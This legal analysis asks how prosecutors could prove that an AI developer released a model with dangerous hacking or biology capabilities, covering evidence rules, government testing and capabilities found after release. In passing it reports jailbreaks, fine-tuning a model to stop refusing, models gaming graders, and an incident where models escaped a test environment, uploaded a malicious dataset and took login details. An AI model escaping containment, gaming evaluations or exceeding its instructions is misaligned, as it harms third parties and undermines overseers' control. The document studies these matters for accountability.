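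Some labels also allow for future improvements to a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument that a developer could make for a model's safety, with a buffer for a year of better prompting and software, plus some further training. A developer using this approach could announce that a model had no safety margin left while the model still lacked the dangerous capability. That announcement would give a prosecutor some help if the statute covers models that somebody "can easily modify", but very little if the statute says "exhibits". The paper also explains that these arguments presume the system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and a prosecutor can't rely on that presumption.

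OpenAI's September statement about Astra went further than declining to rule something out, but the prosecutor would still have to show what it was based on. In the April 2025 version of the framework, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The defence would quote Irregular's doubts about fully hardened targets. The prosecutor would answer with Astra's success on AISI's hardened network, and the defence would point out the router mistake. The jury would then be weighing the tests rather than the company's label. The company's definition may also differ from the one in the statute.

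Anthropic's finding on CB-1 raises the same question about what its writers meant by "reached." In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. Whoever made the 2026 finding would have to tell the jury whether it was a measurement or another precaution. If the prosecutor put the CB-1 finding in evidence, Anthropic could ask under Rule 106 that the jury hear about CB-2 at the same time.

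The cautious statements are much stronger as evidence of awareness. A company that writes "cannot rule out" has recorded that it saw a risk. That is strong evidence of recklessness, which is apparently the standard in the Sanders–Casar bill, and it would make it hard to deny "reason to know" under Hawley and Murphy's bill. It doesn't establish the knowledge that *Staples* requires. Prosecutors can't get around this by arguing that the company deliberately avoided the truth, because a company that keeps testing and publishes its doubts is doing roughly the opposite. The statement can even help the defence on recklessness if the company also put real safeguards in place.

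### Whose interest the assessment served

At trial, each side will have reasons to distrust the same documents. The company will say that it issued its warnings as a matter of policy, not because it believed the model was dangerous. That is a reasonable explanation for a precautionary label, but it is hard to reconcile with the engineer's four successes, and harder still with any sales material that promoted the model's hacking skill. The company can't easily claim both that it exaggerated to customers and that it was only being careful with regulators.

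When a developer's tests suggest that its model is safe, the prosecutor will argue that the company was judging its own product. McCaslin and colleagues compare the risk of biased reporting to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They also warn that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only tests run with its safeguards on. Their checklist asks developers to describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. A prosecutor should subpoena records of such disagreement, because an engineer's dissent that was left out of the system card would be better evidence than anything the card contains.

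A company that calls its model dangerous and delays the release loses revenue from the delay, which is a reason to believe it. But a dangerous model is also a powerful one, which may appeal to some investors, so a company's self-interest doesn't always favour playing down the danger.

Outside testers are of limited help, because the developer usually decides which version they test, for how long and with which safeguards. Even METR relied partly on OpenAI's own scores when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurors also need to know who did the work. Holmes put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on favourable reports about her technology and presented the reports as independent validation, but witnesses from those companies testified that they hadn't validated it. An outside report counts as the developer's own statement only if the developer adopts it. Printing its conclusions with approval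 in a system card would probably count as adoption, but printing them next to a rebuttal wouldn't.

### Whether prosecutions would make developers less candid

If a developer's cautious statements about its model can help convict someone, its staff may stop writing them. They might run fewer tests, or describe the results to a lawyer by phone. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 at which speakers raised two aims that are slightly in tension. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked companies and the government to publish more about capabilities and incidents, and Senator Hawley argued that developers should pay for the harm their products cause.

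The fear is reasonable but easy to overstate. Developers need capability tests to know what they are selling. Their reports are already useful to civil plaintiffs, and California has sued OpenAI over matters that companies discuss in those reports. A criminal offence adds a risk to individuals, who write the emails. The engineer in the payroll case would probably still run her thirty tests, but she might not write down what she concluded from them.

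Legislators could make testing compulsory, but the company would still control how thoroughly to test the model and how plainly to describe the results. California's act partly addresses the second problem by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it can do little about vague ones.

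Protected reporting is the other obvious answer. NASA runs a confidential system where American pilots can report their mistakes, and the aviation regulator won't use those reports to punish them. But the protection excludes accidents and criminal offences, so it doesn't cover the situation that worries AI developers. A statute could go further and bar prosecutors from using anything they learned through a report. In *Braswell*, the Supreme Court described the heavy burden this kind of immunity puts on prosecutors, who must then prove that all their evidence came from independent sources. A company could therefore make itself very difficult to prosecute by reporting its worst test results early.

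A narrower protection would work like Rule 407. Prosecutors could use a precautionary label to prove awareness, but not to prove that the model had the capability. They would lose almost nothing, since the label is weak proof of capability. The protection would also do little to encourage candour, because executives fear proof that they knew. Excluding that proof would mean giving up the best evidence in the case, and if the offence requires knowledge, there may be no case without it.

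## Using a government institute's assessment as evidence

Prosecutors can use a company's report against it because the company wrote it. They would probably prefer a report from CAISI or AISI, since neither institute sells the model and jurors tend to trust a government laboratory. Suppose that in the payroll case CAISI ran the forty tests with AISI's help and reported that the model could break into a small office network. The prosecutor still couldn't simply hand that report to an American jury.

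The report is hearsay. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records, but the exception is narrower in criminal cases. Prosecutors can use it to show what a public office did, or to prove matters that officials observed and had a legal duty to report, unless those officials were law-enforcement staff. They can't use it to admit the findings of an official investigation. Either side can do that in a civil case, but in a criminal case only the accused can, and only against the government.

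In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a civil suit over the crash of a Navy training plane, the Supreme Court read "factual findings" to include an investigator's conclusions and opinions. CAISI's conclusion about the payroll model therefore counts as a factual finding. A customer suing the company could offer it as evidence, but a prosecutor couldn't. If CAISI had concluded that the model couldn't break in, the company could show the jury the report unless the prosecutor proved it untrustworthy.

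The prosecutor might offer only the observation that the model reached the server in twelve runs. She would have to show that the testers had a legal duty to report it, which is doubtful because, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities. The defence would also cite *United States v. Oates* (1977), in which the Second Circuit counted Customs Service chemists as law-enforcement staff and kept out their report identifying a powder as heroin. The court also refused to admit the report under the business-records exception. Other courts have read *Oates* narrowly, and people who test models to advise on their release are not much like customs chemists, so some judges might admit the count.

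### Who has to take the stand

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives a criminal defendant the right to face the witnesses against him. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the clause has barred an absent witness's "testimonial" statements unless she is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine her. Roughly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to create evidence for a prosecution.

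The Supreme Court has applied a defendant's right to confront witnesses to laboratory evidence. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used analysts' sworn certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine, and the Court held that the analysts had to appear. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the laboratory sent a colleague who knew the procedures but hadn't done or watched the blood test. The Court held that he couldn't stand in for the analyst, whom the laboratory had put on unpaid leave without saying why. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a substitute expert used an absent analyst's notes to give what the state called his own opinion about some drugs. The Court held that if the notes support the opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is using them for their truth. It sent the case back for the Arizona court to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

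A CAISI report written to advise on a release probably isn't testimonial, but the hearsay rule still keeps its findings out. If the Justice Department requested the forty test runs after opening an investigation, the testers' notes would be much like the cocaine certificates that the Supreme Court held to be testimonial in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*.

A capability evaluation involves many more people than a drug test. AISI built Zero Energy, its hardened practice network, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design, according to Help Net Security. In the payroll case, the team might look like this:

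| Team member | Contribution | Does the prosecution need her testimony? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI engineer | Started the runs, read the twelve successful logs, wrote the conclusion | Yes, as its main expert |
| Contractor | Built the mock-up | Yes, if it relies on her word that real offices look like this |
| AISI tester in London | Ran half the attempts and reset the network between them | Yes, unless the computers' own records show the resets |
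| CAISI director | Approved the report | No |

*Melendez-Diaz* doesn't require everyone who handled the evidence to testify. But under *Smith*, the engineer can't tell the jury that the London tester reset the network every time if she knows this only from the tester's notes and those notes are testimonial.

The tester may be hard to bring to court, because an American subpoena doesn't reach a British citizen in Britain. In exceptional circumstances, the judge can order a deposition abroad, with cross-examination, and have the recording played to the jury. Live video is riskier. In *United States v. Yates* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit threw out convictions because two witnesses had testified by video from Australia. The Supreme Court suggested a simpler solution in *Bullcoming*, which was to have the analyst who could testify retest the blood. Similarly, if somebody has preserved the snapshot,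 the American engineer can repeat all forty attempts herself.

English law is less strict. Section 127 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets an expert base her opinion on a colleague's written statement without the colleague testifying, provided the party calling her gives notice and the judge doesn't think fairness requires otherwise.

The model's commands and the scoring program's output aren't a person's statements, and federal appeals courts have generally held that raw machine data falls outside the Confrontation Clause. The prosecutor must still show that the logs are what she claims they are, and a signed certificate may not be enough. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a case in which a New York federal court refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their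 origins or reliability.

The same is true of an AI system that reads the logs. CAISI has built one to look for cheating in its own tests, and found that models had used leaked solutions and gamed the graders. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) points out that a defendant can't cross-examine a machine-learning model. The engineer should therefore read the twelve successful logs herself instead of telling the jury that a language model found nothing wrong with them. The draft rule on AI evidence wouldn't have settled the matter soon, because it couldn't have taken effect before December 2029, and officials have since begun moving to shelve it.

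### What the prosecution must hand over

Suppose CAISI also ran the simple harness, the model succeeded in two of forty attempts, and one of the testers wrote an email doubting that the mock-up resembled a real office. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors violate due process if they suppress evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended this duty to evidence known to others acting on the government's behalf in the case, even if the prosecutor has never seen it.

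Whether CAISI acted on the government's behalf depends on what it did. If its staff tested the model for the investigators, it is almost certainly part of the prosecution team. If it tested the model a year earlier and later sent the report to a prosecutor who asked for it, the answer is less clear. Courts look at whether the prosecutor and the other body investigated together, and whether the prosecutor controls that body or has ready access to its files. In *United States v. Gupta* (2012), a New York federal judge ordered prosecutors to search the Securities and Exchange Commission's interview notes for *Brady* material because prosecutors and the Commission had interviewed witnesses jointly.

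Recent changes help the defence a little. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the center's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department says its task force will work with the head of the president's Super Intelligence Force. CAISI also lists working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as one of its duties. Still, sharing a policy office doesn't amount to a joint investigation, and most judges would want to know what CAISI did in the particular case.

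AISI is part of the British government, so American prosecutors can't order it to open its files. But CAISI, its American counterpart, has whatever AISI sent it during joint testing, and the defence should ask for that material specifically.

Under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the prosecution must, on request, hand over scientific test results that it holds and that are material to the defence. That should cover the two successes in forty if CAISI is part of the prosecution team. Since December 2022 the rule has also required a complete statement of the expert's opinions, where a written summary used to be enough. The statement must include her reasons, her publications from the past ten years and the cases in which she testified in the past four. She must sign it, and the judge must set a deadline that gives the other side a fair chance to respond. An engineer who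 signs a statement months before the trial that the model "can take over a small, weakly defended office network" will find it harder to claim more when she testifies.

The defence will also want the software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use results from a DNA program, TrueAllele, against a man accused of murder. The program's maker said the source code was a trade secret, and offered to let the defence expert read it only under strict conditions. The appeal court ordered access under a protective order, both to the code and to the records of testing, bug reports and changes. It considered whether the defence had given a sound reason for the request, how specific the request was, and how the judge could protect the company's secrets. It also noted that independent reviewers had found errors in similar programs after reading their code.

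The harness, the grader and the file that builds the mock-up correspond to TrueAllele's code. An institute has a weaker claim to trade secrets than a company, and some of the software is already public. CAISI tested a Chinese model in 2026 with a basic agent from Inspect, a set of testing tools that AISI publishes. Reading the code could reveal a faulty grader or a password that the testers left behind, but not how often real offices have the weaknesses in the mock-up. *Pickett* binds only New Jersey's lower courts, and a California appeal court refused access to TrueAllele's code in 2015.

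### Official conclusions without reasons

A prosecutor who can't use CAISI's findings might instead call an official to testify that the government has classified the model as dangerous. The Seventh Circuit considered similar testimony in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009). Doli Pulungan had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. The scopes needed one if their maker had built them to military specifications, and a State Department official testified that the department had decided they were on its list of controlled arms. The department had never published or explained that decision.

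Judge Easterbrook wrote that when an unnamed official makes a designation on unstated criteria and the government keeps it in a drawer until a criminal trial, the government is using a tactic usually associated with totalitarian regimes. The court reversed Pulungan's conviction, partly because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew he needed a licence. In *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013), the First Circuit threw out two convictions for exporting electronic parts because the trial judge had told jurors to accept the State Department's view, formed after the exports, that the parts were on the Munitions List.

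The AI case closest to *Pulungan* arose in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of one model, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else, with much stronger safeguards on Fable 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both versions. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it shut both versions down.

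According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The warning came from Amazon researchers, through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that officials also worried about unauthorised access from China.

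On 30 June, when the department lifted the controls, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had left out. Anthropic had since given the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

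Anthropic's answer is stronger on some charges than on others. Eight equally able models are a very good defence to a charge of giving users abilities they can't get elsewhere, but the same result helps to prove a charge of releasing a model that can exploit software flaws. The prosecutor would also have much better evidence than the order, because Anthropic wrote in the June post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic would have little basis for objecting to the use of its own statement.

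The order itself proves almost nothing about either version, because officials relied on another company's findings about safeguards and may also have been concerned about China. But Ted Lieu's office says he cited the two models as having hacking capabilities so advanced that the department restricted them. Jurors could easily infer the same thing from the order, so a judge should usually keep it from them.

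Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous if they charged a company with disobeying such an order. Deliberately breaking export controls is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the jury would mainly have to decide whether the company knew about the order and ignored it. *Pulungan* is less help to a defendant who received the letter, because the court mainly objected to a decision that nobody outside the government could have known about.

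### Tests that the public can't see

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results, according to *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). An accused company might therefore never have seen the test on which the case depends. The group Protect Democracy had to sue to get 132 pages of records about the framework, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

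The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs such material in criminal trials. Congress passed it because defendants were threatening to reveal secrets unless prosecutors dropped their cases. In the payroll case it would work roughly as follows:

1. Before handing over documents, the prosecutor can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let her remove classified details or supply a summary.
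2. The defence must give notice of any classified information it wants to use.
3. In a closed hearing, the judge decides what is admissible. She can accept a substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make his defence.
4. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses to release the material, the judge can dismiss the charge or take a milder step, such as striking the expert's testimony.

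A summary may work for hacking. Jurors could hear that the model found an unknown flaw in a database program and ran commands on the server, without being told which program it was. A summary works badly for biology, where the experts might disagree about whether a question tested a rare skill or textbook knowledge, and jurors couldn't judge that from a one-line description. A defence expert with a security clearance could read the question, but the executive on trial might not be allowed to, even though he may understand it best.

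If a test question is classified, the prosecution can't show it to the jury while withholding it from the defendant. In *United States v. Abu Ali* (2008), the Fourth Circuit held that prosecutors had violated the Confrontation Clause by giving jurors uncensored documents that the defendant had seen only with parts removed. It upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. Where possible, a prosecutor should commission an unclassified test of the same ability. The payroll mock-up is already unclassified.

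Most private test questions are not classified, so the Act doesn't apply to them. The judge can issue an ordinary protective order that lets the defence team read the questions but not publish them.

### How neutral the testers are

Even when the engineer testifies and the defence has her files, jurors may trust her too much because she works for the government. The defence can always question a witness about bias, and CAISI's work on Chinese models would give it plenty to ask about.

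In September 2025 CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, some of them private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them than agents based on the American models.

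The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused CAISI of turning open science into a security scare, and noted that its report had no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. The criticism is fair as far as Lutnick's language goes, but it doesn't show that the measurements were wrong. CAISI had claimed that the models were easy to misuse and hijack, not that DeepSeek had put something harmful in them.

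The alarming numbers concern safeguards, but the Chinese models were less capable, especially at hacking. An expert who told jurors that "CAISI found DeepSeek dangerous" would mislead them if the charge were about what a model can do.

CAISI's later reports are harder to call propaganda. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers, using the developer's recommended settings and a set of tests chosen in advance, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. But it also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI said that publicly available hijacking attacks had never succeeded against the model.

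A cross-examiner would also find a weakness in the V4 Pro evaluation. CAISI gave V4 Pro a score of 32 per cent on 285 hard hacking problems, but it ran only some of them and estimated the rest with a statistical model. That model assigns each AI a single level of ability and each problem a difficulty, then calculates the chance of success from the difference. This is sensible for comparing many AI systems, but a juror asked to be sure that V4 Pro can do a particular thing needs evidence of a problem it actually solved.

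A biased institute could also do harm through its choice of what to test and publish, even if all its numbers are right. The White House reportedly pushed out CAISI director Collin Burns over his ties to Anthropic four days after he started, and his successor resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An accused company that had quarrelled with the administration would question the engineer about who chose its model for testing and whether CAISI tested competitors' models as hard.

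### Testing by invitation

The institutes depend on the companies whose models they test. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release, but doesn't require it. Anthropic promised in June to assign staff to work alongside government evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. That would probably improve the tests, but it would also make an Anthropic employee a possible witness against the company.

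If prosecutors start using results from voluntary tests, developers will have a reason to stop volunteering or to send a weaker version of the model. Congress could remove that choice. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access before releasing certain models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a statute could also give testers a clear legal duty to report what they observe, which would strengthen the argument for admitting the bare count under Rule 803(8). However, the NSA would probably classify much of what it found.

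The other proposal is to use independent auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they choose. This overlooks CAISI and AISI but is right about most published results. The federation proposes a body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. Gottheimer doubts that outside testers have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews.

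Accreditation would help a prosecutor under Rule 702, because it would supply some of the binding standards that AI testing lacks, and jurors would have less reason to suspect the tester of serving either side. The auditor would still have to testify, since a private laboratory that tests something for the police is also producing evidence for a trial. The defence could be worse off in one respect, because an auditor with no ties to the government usually isn't part of the prosecution team, so *Brady* wouldn't reach files that the prosecutor never received. The defence would need a subpoena, and under *United States v. Nixon* (1974) it would have to show that the documents were relevant and admissible and describe them specifically, which is difficult if it doesn't know they exist. Congress could fix this by requiring auditors to disclose their full test records to any defendant against whom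 prosecutors use their results.

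## Capabilities found only after release

Any test result describes the model on the day of the test, but the offence of releasing a dangerous model is committed on the day of release. Suppose the payroll company released its model on 2 March, after its own tests had found nothing alarming. In September a security researcher used the model to get into a payroll server, and in October prosecutors ran their forty attempts. The company's lawyer will ask how the jury can know what the model could do in March.

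That depends on what changed in between:

| What changed after release | What a later success proves about release day | Who may have committed the offence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the testers had missed the ability | The model had it all along | The developer |
| Somebody built a better harness or new tools | The weights could support the ability, though perhaps nobody could have used it yet | The developer, if the offence covers what the model can do; otherwise perhaps whoever built the harness |
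| Somebody else trained the model further | Little, unless the offence covers models that people can easily modify | Whoever did the training |
| The developer updated the model | Little about the original version | The developer, on the date of the update |

If the offence requires the developer to know about the capability and the developer honestly missed it, nobody has committed the offence, even if the jury is sure the model could attack a network in March. Anyone who uses the model to attack a real company still commits an ordinary hacking offence.

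### A stronger result eight days later

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it rated the model about as good at hacking as its older model o3. GPT-5 couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) claimed in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 was a far better hacker than those tests suggested. They were writing for XBOW, which sells companies an automated hacking agent for finding their own weaknesses, so this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

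XBOW's agent gives the model tools designed for language models and runs several specialised agents at once under a coordinator. The agent passed 55 per cent of XBOW's own benchmark with a mixture of Anthropic's and Google's models. With GPT-5 it passed 79 per cent and broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

The "doubling" compares GPT-5 with older models inside the same agent, not with its own results in OpenAI's tests. The article gives no score for GPT-5 on the same tasks without the agent, so an expert couldn't use the doubling to tell a jury how much the agent improved GPT-5's performance. XBOW also admits that its checking program wrongly accepted some of GPT-5's attacks of one type.

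The dates are more useful to a prosecutor. XBOW had demonstrated the agent with older models at a security conference the week before, then repeated the run, changing only the model. The harness therefore already existed at about the time OpenAI released GPT-5. If a defendant's model succeeded in this way, the prosecutor could argue that the company had missed an ability that somebody could have used at once. She couldn't argue this about a harness invented a year later. The same reasoning applies to the civilian ammunition in *Olofson*. The expert's second test would have proved much less if that ammunition had gone on sale only after Olofson lent out the rifle.

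Other claims combine the effects of several changes. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says its agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, thanks to extra training and human expertise. This is also a vendor's claim. An expert would need to know how the model did without the training and without the human help before using such a result against the original developer.

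### When somebody else trains the model

A company that publishes its model's weights can expect other people to train the model further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), safety testing for such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss before releasing the model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles.

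The biology training improved many scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. In tests with SecureBio it did about as well as o3, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking training made little difference. Every model tested, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but on a live system somebody would probably notice.

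A developer that runs a study like this has evidence from before the release, and a low result is a good defense against a charge of recklessness. But Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of the model, which they say had similar abilities to the released one, and a prosecutor would want stronger evidence that the two matched. They also found that most of the hacking failures came from general faults, such as mismanaging time and struggling with tools. A better harness might repair some of those faults, so the low score is weaker evidence of what the model could do a year later.

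The paper also lists what the team didn't try, including specialist hacking software and harnesses that divide the work among several agents. If an outsider later succeeded with one of these, the prosecutor would say that OpenAI had foreseen it. OpenAI would answer that careful researchers always list such possibilities and that it had no reason to think this one would work. That answer should be enough if the offence requires knowledge, but it is less convincing if "reason to know" is sufficient.

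### The weekend after a release

The Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing in 2026 to a dangerous capability being discovered after release. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking, but said it was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. That weekend, Sol and a stronger unreleased model carried out such an attack. According to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*, they got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for them, then uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, collected login details and reached its internal servers.

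The gap of a few days would be a minor problem for a prosecutor who charged OpenAI with releasing Sol. She would have more trouble showing which model did what, because OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models. If the stronger model, which OpenAI hadn't released, did the hard parts, the attack is poor evidence about Sol. OpenAI could also point out that a single success doesn't contradict its statement about *reliably* carrying out attacks.

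The prosecutor would need evidence of what Sol can do alone. AISI began a hacking test on 25 July and later identified 19 events in it where models went beyond their instructions. OpenAI says two of those events involved Sol. They are mainly evidence of propensity, but their logs might also contain evidence of what Sol could do without the stronger model.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 is evidence about the model's safeguards on release day, but it reveals no new ability if weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic maintains.

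### Two versions with one name

When a developer updates a model, the updated version has its own release date. In August, OpenAI gave some ChatGPT subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while people using Sol in Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July version. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month. A charge that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would leave the jury unsure which version it covers. A test of the August version is also weak evidence about the July version, because the update may have added the ability.

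Smaller changes can matter too. GPT-5 included a router that chose which model would answer each request, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the router was continuously trained on users' behaviour. The card also warns that scores for models in live use may differ slightly from those published at launch.

### Working backwards from a later test

Drink-driving trials often raise the same difficulty, because the police test the driver after he has stopped driving. An expert can try to work out his earlier alcohol level by back-calculation, also called retrograde extrapolation. Blood alcohol rises while the body absorbs the alcohol and then falls as the liver removes it, so a single reading doesn't show whether the driver's level was rising or falling.

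In *Raul Mata v. The State of Texas* (2001), Judge Keasler describes a driver an officer stopped at 3.05 a.m. At 5.14 a.m. the driver, Mata, gave two breath samples, two minutes apart, that showed an alcohol level of 0.19. The legal limit for driving was 0.10. The state's expert told the jury that Mata's level while driving was probably between 0.13 and 0.23. The expert didn't know Mata's weight, what he had eaten, or how much he had drunk and when. He had assumed a normal drinking pattern, and admitted that somebody who had quickly drunk a lot of spirits just before the stop could have been under the limit while driving.

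The Texas court held that the trial judge should have excluded the estimate. It accepted that back-calculation can be reliable, depending on the delay, the number and spacing of the tests, and what the expert knows about the driver. Several well-spaced tests can make up for knowing little about the driver, but an expert with one late test needs to know a lot. Courts elsewhere have also become more careful. The UNC School of Government's *Articles related to mata v. texas* describes *State v. Babich* (2017) as moving North Carolina from readily allowing this testimony to treating it with caution.

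English courts ask for similar caution. In *Gumbley v Cunningham* (1989), the House of Lords said that prosecutors shouldn't rely on back-calculation unless it is easily understood and clearly establishes that the driver was over the limit. *R v Andrew Hodnitt* (2003), a summary by the London solicitors' association LCCSA, reports a conviction that failed because prosecutors couldn't rule out that the driver had been drinking in the hour before his crash.

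Suppose a driver has 60 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood two hours after driving, and the limit is 80. According to *Back to the future*, British guidance assumes the body removes between 9 and 29 milligrams an hour. Even if he had absorbed everything he drank by the time he drove, his level then could have been anywhere from 78 to 118. He was probably over the limit, but a jury couldn't be sure.

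### A release-day test

The equivalent for an AI model would be a test of the unchanged snapshot with the tools available on release day. One part of this is easier than with alcohol. Stored weights don't change, so an expert who can confirm that she has the March file needn't estimate anything about the model itself. But people write better harnesses, learn which prompts work and publish accounts of successful attacks. To keep all that out of the payroll test, the testers would need:

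- harness software in a version that existed on 2 March, which they can often get because public code repositories keep dated copies;
- a token budget that an attacker could plausibly have afforded at March prices;
- no access to web pages published after that date;
- somebody to choose the prompts who hasn't seen the September attack.

Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem with the web, since their model could have looked up answers to the hacking puzzles. They blocked sites that held solutions and pages that mentioned a puzzle by name. Finding a skilled tester who hasn't heard about the September attack would be harder, because that attack is probably the reason for the trial.

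If the model reached the payroll server in three of forty attempts under these conditions, that would be good evidence it could do so in March. If it failed all forty, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, but the prosecutor would have only the October result. She would need an expert to adjust that result for seven months of progress. No accepted rate exists for how fast harnesses improve, and an expert who made one up would be in a worse position than the expert in *Mata*.

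Legislatures have found ways to avoid back-calculation for alcohol. Keasler notes that many American states presume a driver guilty if a reasonably prompt later test puts him over the limit, unless he shows otherwise. English law assumes that a driver's alcohol level was at least as high when driving as in the sample. According to LCCSA's *Griffiths v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2002), a driver can't rebut that assumption with expert evidence that his level was still rising. In *R v Drummond* (2002), Lord Justice Longmore considered the defence for drivers who drank after driving, which they must prove themselves.

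English drink-driving law assumes that a driver's alcohol level at the time of the offence was at least as high as in the later test. Congress could similarly presume that an ability found within, say, ninety days of a model's release was there from the start. But the English assumption often favors the driver, because alcohol levels fall once the drink is absorbed. A presumption about AI would usually work against the defendant, because the tools used with a model improve after release. American courts would also object to making a defendant disprove an element of the crime.

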